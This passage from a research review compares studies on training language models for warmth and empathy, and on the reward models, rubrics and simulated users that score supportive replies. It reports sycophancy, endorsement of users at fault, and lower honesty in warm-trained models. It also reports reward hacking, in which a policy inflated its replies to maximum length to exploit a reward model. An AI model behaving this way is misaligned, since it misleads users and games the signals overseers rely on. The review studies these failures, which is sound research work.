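Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible for the extra errors. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models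 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this control for only two models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The published version adds GPT-4o, but that comparison is the least exact of the three because the cold GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked a more basic control, a model fine-tuned on the original replies without any rewriting. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters. One version of each learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are the shares of correct answers on three of the tests that both groups used:

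| Model | Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| | Original replies | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| | Warm replies | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54% | 82% | 66% |
| | Original replies | 49% | 73% | 63% |
| | Warm replies | 45% | 76% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | None | 49% | 73% | 68% |
| | Original replies | 35% | 70% | 58% |
| | Warm replies | 44% | 71% | 59% |

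Averaged over the nine comparisons, accuracy fell by about 6 points after training on either kind of reply. DeepSeek lost the most accuracy from training on the original replies, while Llama and Qwen lost somewhat more from the warm replies on trivia and medicine. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, since the models were trained on long, open-ended conversations and then tested on single factual questions.

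This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations can reduce accuracy without any added warmth. It doesn't rule out an effect of warmth in the earlier study, because the two groups ran their controls on different models. The cold control used Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, while the control with the original replies used only 8-billion-parameter models. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their smallest model lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning on this material, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the replies are warm.

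The comparison replies also differ. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in the earlier study, but the original replies came from whichever version of ChatGPT people were using when they shared their conversations. If those replies were less accurate, a model trained on them could do worse for reasons unrelated to tone. Researchers could separate these explanations by training small and large models on original, cold and warm replies to the same number of conversations.

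The reply's sycophancy test also can't show much harm from warmth, because the untrained models already chose the user's answer 94 to 96% of the time. In this test, the user states a view before the model answers an opinion question about philosophy, politics or language research. The earlier study found some of its largest effects in a different task, correcting a sad user who states a false fact.

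One of the reply's own comparisons suggests that warmth should not be applied everywhere. Shi and colleagues drew 4,803 prompts from the training portions of ten existing datasets, which they matched to the abilities under test, and had GPT-4o answer each prompt twice. One set of answers was always warm. The other matched its tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for prompts that invite sycophancy and warm ones for emotional support. General accuracy stayed much closer to the untrained models' than after training on the shared conversations. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm version scored lower than the adaptive one for all three models:

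| Model | Untrained | Always warm | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The two sets of answers may differ in more than tone, since a firm answer to a flattering prompt also shows how to disagree. Even so, models that were warm in every reply were less honest than adaptive models, which were warm only where it suited the task. The always-warm models were not worse on every kind of accuracy, since they matched or beat the adaptive ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA.

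Emotion in the user's message had mixed effects too. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions and gave them to untrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Honesty on MASK improved in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points. Medical reasoning accuracy fell in five, and the untrained Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. The test didn't include the models trained on the original and warm versions of the shared conversations, so it doesn't show whether warmth makes a model more likely to give emotional users wrong answers.

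Both studies mainly trained models to imitate written replies, but Shi and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for empathy that also included terms for length and quality. The model's replies became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty about its own beliefs declined, and its resistance to sycophancy fell slightly. The researchers describe the result as preliminary because it comes from one model, one set of training choices and one run.

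This result resembles the earlier group's finding, but it lacks the kind of control recommended in the reply itself, so reinforcement learning with some other reward might have lowered the same scores. Zhang, Xie and colleagues included such a comparison for endorsement, and Qwen models trained on the emotion score without endorsement-seeking users showed no change in endorsement. In that experiment, rewarding a user's improved mood didn't by itself make the model more lenient. They didn't test factual accuracy in the same way, so it is unknown whether choosing the users carefully would also prevent the losses in recall and honesty.

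## Comparison with reward models trained on human ratings

Simulated users and written checklists are meant to replace reward models that learn from people's ratings. To find out whether they work better, a developer would have to train copies of the same model, one with each kind of reward, and have people judge the results.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer trains one model on a simulated user's emotion score and another on a reward model built from human ratings. When a user describes shouting at a friend, people prefer the first model's reply. The developer can attribute this preference to the difference in reward only if both models had the same base model, training prompts, writing instructions, algorithm and amount of training.

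The amount of training is hard to equalise. A simulated user needs several model calls to score one conversation, while a reward model can score a reply in one pass, so equal numbers of updates can use very different amounts of computation. The developer should report both the number of updates and the computation used. The stopping point should also be chosen in advance, because a flaw in a reward may appear only after hundreds of training steps, and stopping early would hide it.

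The people who judge the results should not know which model wrote which reply. They also should not have supplied the ratings that trained the reward model, because the test would then measure how well a model has learned their preferences. A model that supplied one of the rewards should not be a judge for the same reason. The most informative raters would be people who had brought their own problems to the models. Each training run also needs repeating, because runs with the same settings can differ as much as they did in the endorsement experiments.

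### A model judge against a general reward model

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, come close to this design. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 single messages from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset, after GPT-4o had added a persona and a fuller scenario to each. The policy writes a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives three scores, based on the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's account of empathy as a cycle between two people:

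- Resonation: does the analysis identify the user's feeling, its cause and any unspoken need?
- Expression: does the reply convey this understanding in natural language, without stock phrases?
- Reception: would the user feel supported by the reply?

A further "bystander" score covers clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery. With all four scores between 0 and 1, the reward is

reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

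The first term is the harmonic mean, which a single low score lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. A reply that scores 0.9 for both resonation and expression but 0.3 for reception has an ordinary average of 0.70 and a harmonic mean of 0.54. With a bystander score of 0.6, the reward falls by another 0.20, to 0.34.

The researchers also trained the base model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that led a standard benchmark for such models. They tested RLVER's released model without retraining it, and trained another version with PARTNER's classifier reward. A model judge scored the results on EQBench3, with the separate qualities out of 20 and the overall score out of 100:

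| Training | Demonstrated empathy | Warmth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 10.4 | 60.1 |
| None, highest score in eight runs | 12.6 | 11.0 | 61.6 |
| PARTNER's classifier reward | 12.4 | 11.2 | 59.7 |
| RLVER's released model | 13.3 | 11.5 | 61.8 |
| General reward model | 13.4 | 11.6 | 62.3 |
| PERM | 14.3 | 12.7 | 66.6 |

The models trained with the simulated user's reward and with the general reward model scored half a point apart. That difference means little, since the untrained model gained 1.5 points just from taking the best of eight runs. RLVER's model also had different training data. Only PERM's lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

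A model judge may also score human writing too low. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on human-written replies from the dataset, its overall score fell to 38.2. They attribute the drop to noisy and uneven replies, but the judge may instead be marking down short, informal messages. Human supporters also scored poorly with the model judge in the MINT experiments.

The blinded study with 68 people is therefore more useful. On EQBench3 scenarios, participants preferred PERM's replies to those of the model trained with the general reward model in 66.7% of comparisons for empathy and 72.2% for overall emotional intelligence. On EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the training messages, the figures were 61.1% for overall emotional intelligence and 50.0% for empathy, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

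This is good evidence that a carefully designed model judge can be a better reward than a general reward model. It doesn't show how PERM would compare with a reward model trained on people's ratings of supportive replies, because Skywork-Reward-V2 learned general preferences from data that people and AI systems curated together. The study also left out RLVER's model, so it didn't compare a simulated user's reward with a human-trained one. The raters read single replies to somebody else's message.

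### The same preference pairs used in two ways

A reward model can fail because its training data are poor or because its scores are easy to exploit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, a technical report from the company NatureSelect, trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs, so the data cannot explain the difference between them. They made the pairs in five steps:

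1. A language model selected human-written conversations in which the user needed empathy.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred the user's personality, preferences and sensitivities from each conversation. It then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5.
3. The labeller who had originally annotated the conversation checked the results.
4. Gemini rewrote the replies with grades of 3 or lower into a best version. The researchers left better replies alone because rewriting often made them worse.
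5. The researchers paired the best version with lower-graded replies.

One of the two reward models, WorldPM-72B, gives each reply a single number. The other is a judge with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two replies. The researchers tested both on familiar kinds of pairs and on pairs with replies by a different model, Kimi K2:

| Reward model | Familiar pairs | Replies by Kimi K2 |
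|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, single number | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Trained judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained judge, 8B | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The judges were scored more strictly than WorldPM. A judge got credit only if it chose the right reply in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. This difference in scoring explains part of WorldPM's lead.

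WorldPM nevertheless failed when the researchers used it to train a policy. Within a few steps, replies grew to the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. The preferred replies in the training pairs had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. With the trained judge, the reward rose steadily and replies didn't grow out of control.

The judge gives a reply a reward of 1 if it prefers the reply to a fixed reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The reference is a middling Gemini reply, graded 3. If one of four sampled replies beats it, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four win or all four lose, the advantages are all zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

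Binary rewards reduce the problem of near ties. Suppose the judge gives four replies a 56, 57, 58 and 59% chance of beating the reference. With these percentages as rewards, GRPO would treat the fourth reply as far better than the first. With binary rewards, all four earn 1 and the policy doesn't change. But a reply just above the threshold earns as much as an excellent one, and a small error in the judge's estimate near the threshold can turn a 0 into a 1.

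Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried both changes, adding a reference answer and using binary rewards, on WorldPM. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples without a reference answer and about 4,000 with one. Binary rewards also delayed it, but neither change prevented it, so the judge's written reasoning may matter too. However, the stable run also used a second reward, for sounding human, which could have discouraged very long replies. Because the runs differed in several ways, the stability can't be attributed to any one difference.

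For this second reward, too, accuracy on saved examples was a poor predictor of how well a classifier would work in training. The researchers built one classifier that saw only a single message and another that also saw the conversation. The first correctly told human from machine writing in 90.8% of test cases and 90.6% of deliberately difficult ones, compared with 89.4% and 31.3% for the second. But training with the first led the policy to write natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in context, so the researchers had to use the second.

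The company's evidence for the finished model, Echo-N1, comes from its own tests. A model judge preferred Echo-N1 to its base model, Qwen3-32B, in 79.9% of comparisons on a private benchmark of empathy. In 30 simulated conversations, Echo-N1 met the company's standard for success in 14 and the base model in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped judge these conversations and also produced the preference pairs, so Echo-N1 may have learned Gemini's preferences. With only 30 cases, the 47% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 64%.

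### Do annotators drift towards their own preferences?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues let Gemini grade the replies because people differ in what comforts them, and an annotator cannot fully take the user's position. They argue that annotators' judgements would "inevitably drift" towards their own preferences, while Gemini can infer the user's preferences from the conversation and grade accordingly.

The claim about annotators has some support, since Kumar and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and experts agreed only weakly with recipients. But language models are outsiders too, and their judgments can vary from model to model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reacted differently to generic comfort when they played the same users in SAGE. Annotators' weak agreement with recipients therefore doesn't show that Gemini would agree with recipients more closely.

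The check by the original labeller could fill this gap if that person was the one seeking support, because the reward should capture their preference and drifting towards it would not be a fault. If the labeller was the supporter or an outside reader, the original objection applies to them too. The labeller also saw Gemini's analysis before giving an opinion, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The description of the check doesn't include a rejection rate.

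Zhang, Sun and colleagues also say that users often can't describe their own needs reliably, which makes the first part of their argument harder to test. Someone may say they like enthusiastic replies but want calm, practical ones under stress. If neither annotators nor users can identify a good reply, it is unclear what could show that Gemini was wrong. But a person who can't predict what will help may still know how a particular reply made them feel. Researchers could ask people seeking support to rank several replies right after reading them, then have annotators and Gemini rank the same replies. If the argument is right, Gemini's rankings should be closer to the users' than the annotators' are.

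*From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports data that come close to such a test. It uses 672 conversations in which people brought their own tasks to a chatbot, from writing to handling distressing situations. Participants reported beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had perceived. A reward model trained on these ratings correlated with them at 0.43. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge to score in fixed steps, reached only 0.235.

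If the two tests were comparable, the model trained on recipients' ratings matched those ratings better. Even a correlation of 0.43, though, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings. The result also doesn't refute the case for Gemini, because GPT-4o compared the conversations with the researchers' description of suitable empathy rather than inferring each user's preferences.

### Overall empathy and its separate parts

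Participants in those conversations also rated separate dimensions of empathy, including affective and cognitive empathy. Shayegani and colleagues had GPT-4 label the chatbot's messages as empathetic or not, and compared the labels with the ratings for each dimension. The labels matched the average over all dimensions most closely. The researchers conclude that language models can recognize empathy in general but are worse at recognizing its separate dimensions.

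Another possible explanation is that an average contains less random error than any single rating in it, so a judge could agree more closely with the average even if it assessed every dimension equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how reliable the ratings of each dimension are. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about rubrics that score each kind of empathy separately.

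In the same ratings, people wanted much more empathy when dealing with distress than when learning a skill, so a developer could reward replies for matching the desired amount instead of maximising empathy. Shayegani and colleagues tried to match this amount by training "expert adapters", small sets of additional weights, for four groups of tasks. They trained the adapters to imitate replies that GPT-4o wrote from a description of suitable empathy for each group.

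The average gap between desired and perceived empathy shrank from 0.49 to 0.12, but no person rated the new replies; the researchers' own reward model predicted how much empathy people would have perceived. Their other reward models had learned to prefer the same patterns of empathy that the adapters had learned to produce, so high scores from them were almost guaranteed. The researchers call for further human evaluation.

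### A high agreement rate can come from easy comparisons

Shi and colleagues trained their own empathy evaluators because they distrusted an existing measure of warmth. That measure compares the probabilities that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to a text under two conditions. The reply "OK." scored 0.153, while a sympathetic reply that offered to listen scored 0.091.

The new evaluators are text classifiers and regression models, trained on about 45,000 texts with empathy scores. About 19,500 come from EmpatheticDialogues and 23,600 from a series of research competitions, whose texts include essays reacting to news stories. Only 2,160 come from the chatbot conversations that Shayegani and colleagues used. This variety may help the evaluators score new kinds of text, but it also mixes different meanings of empathy, because writing movingly about earthquake victims in the news is different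 from replying to a person who needs to feel understood.

To test the evaluators, the researchers built the Empathy Preference Benchmark, with roughly 1,000 cases. Some are everyday problems, such as having packed all the forks before a takeaway meal, and others are factual questions with a known answer. For each case, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply of similar length and content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply for empathy from 1 to 5, and nobody rated more than one reply to the same case. In each pair, the reply with the higher median rating counted as more empathetic.

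The overall results look good for most evaluators, but they depend heavily on which replies are compared:

| Evaluator | Replies of similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Trained regression with a ranking term | 58.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| Trained regression | 58.3% | 97.0% | 77.7% |
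| Trained five-level classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained regression, rescaled | 55.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| Earlier warmth measure | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

All the trained evaluators beat the earlier measure by a wide margin, mostly because that measure almost always gave the short neutral reply the higher score. On pairs of similar length, the earlier measure did about as well as guessing, and the best evaluator scored only 10 points higher. The human ratings explain part of the shortfall, since three to five people can't reliably settle a close case and the researchers counted near ties as disagreements.

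For training, the results on similar replies matter more, because the replies that GRPO compares usually have similar length and content. An evaluator that recognises a curt reply 98% of the time may still give little guidance on which of four decent replies is best. Shi and colleagues used the evaluators only to measure models, so it remains unknown how reliable they would be as a reward.

Learned rewards have the same difficulty with creative writing, though it is a different task. *WritingPreferenceBench* (2025) contains 1,800 pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so a reward model has to predict which text people prefer as writing. Accuracy was 42 points lower than on standard tests. Much of a reward model's apparent ability to predict human preference may therefore come from detecting mistakes and other objective cues. A reward model for supportive replies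 will also have to work without those cues once the policy stops making obvious mistakes.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) bases its reward on comparisons between texts that the policy wrote for the same prompt, so the judge doesn't have to score each text on an absolute scale. The standard rises as the policy improves, whereas Echo-N1's reference answer stays the same. The method still depends on the judge telling two good texts apart, and it can't correct a fault that every sampled text shares. For example, if all the replies to the person who shouted tell them they did nothing wrong, the method still rewards one of them.

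### Where human judgement enters each reward

No single experiment compares all the kinds of reward, but their main differences are clear from the separate studies:

| Reward | Source of human judgement | Cost | Repeatability | View of the dialogue | Differences between people | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | Whoever labelled the dataset | Labelling once, then almost free | Exact | Usually one message or clip | One right answer for everybody | A right label with a poor reply |
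| Text classifiers | Annotators who rated example texts | Labelling once, then cheap | High | Usually one reply and its context | Mostly averaged | Too many tactics in one reply |
| Rubrics with a model judge | Authors of the criteria, and the judge's training | At least one model call per reply | Varies by judge | The conversation so far | Only if the criteria or the judge adapt | Anything missing from the list |
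| Simulated users | Authors of the personas and rules, and the simulator's training | Several model calls per turn | Needs measuring | The whole conversation | Varied, but all invented | More endorsement of people at fault |
| Human-trained reward models | People who rated or compared replies | Repeated collection, then cheap | High | Depends on the ratings | Mostly averaged | Longer replies for their own sake |

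These failures are examples, and they occur in several types of reward. A rubric can also give higher scores to long replies, and a reward model trained on human ratings can give higher scores to endorsement if its raters do.

Every row involves human judgement, including the rewards that need no human labels during training. RLVER used no human-labelled replies, but it chose the eight hidden intentions and the simulator's instructions, and its training set determined how many of the simulated users wanted endorsement. These choices determined much of what counted as a good reply.

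The simulator's own training adds more human judgement. DeepSeek-V3, which plays the users in RLVER, was trained with a learned reward model on questions that have no definite answer. Its ratings of how comforting a reply is may therefore reflect earlier preference data that a developer using it as a simulator never sees. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in PERM, had also already been trained as an assistant.

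In practice, these rewards differ in who supplies the judgement and how easily others can inspect it. Anyone can read RLVER's personas and object that too many users want endorsement. A researcher might find the same imbalance in the ratings used to train a reward model, but couldn't find it by looking at the model's weights. However, ratings can reflect preferences that people share but can't put into words, which a written rule leaves out.

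### Combining rewards

Since each reward misses something different, developers often add several together. A sum lets a policy make up for a low score on one part with a high score on another, as happened with the emotion label in Kardia-R1. PERM's harmonic mean makes this harder, and its researchers tested what each part contributes by removing one at a time:

| Reward | Warmth | Practical social skill | Overall |
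|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 12.7 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| Without resonation | 11.8 | 12.6 | 62.3 |
| Without expression | 12.1 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 11.7 | 13.2 | 65.6 |
| Without the bystander | 13.1 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

Scoring the analysis of the user's feelings had by far the largest effect. Without it, the overall score was the same as with the general reward model. Removing expression or reception changed the total by a point or less, which could be noise. Removing the bystander made the model warmer but less socially skilled, as one would expect if the bystander had been limiting flattery. A model judge again gave these scores, and the people in the user study saw only the full version.

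Zhang, Sun and colleagues used an even stricter method to train their empathy judge. They multiplied a score for its reasoning by 1 if it chose the right reply from a pair and by 0 if it chose the wrong one, so it earned a high reward only when it both reasoned well and chose correctly. Accuracy on new pairs kept improving with this reward, whereas in a run that rewarded only the choice, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy then fell. This supports combining the two scores when training a judge, whose choices can be checked against a label, but a policy that writes supportive replies has no such label.

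A combined reward also protects only the qualities its parts can measure. Shi and colleagues followed PERM's method in their reinforcement learning run but used a different judge model, GLM-4-9B. Factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The bystander score is meant to cover accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. The training messages were also about emotional situations, so the policy got little practice answering factual questions. Shi and colleagues suggest testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

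CARE's rubric generator learns from people's choices, and a model judge then applies the rubrics. CARE scores much lower without those choices, which suggests that a few thousand compared pairs can make an automatic reward far more useful, at least according to the model judge.

A developer with only a few thousand human ratings also has to decide how many to use for training, because ratings used to train a reward can't independently test it. WorldPM chose the right reply in 98% of familiar pairs, yet the policy trained with it learned to write as much as possible. The developer therefore needs some fresh ratings of the trained policy's own replies, from people who played no part in building the reward.
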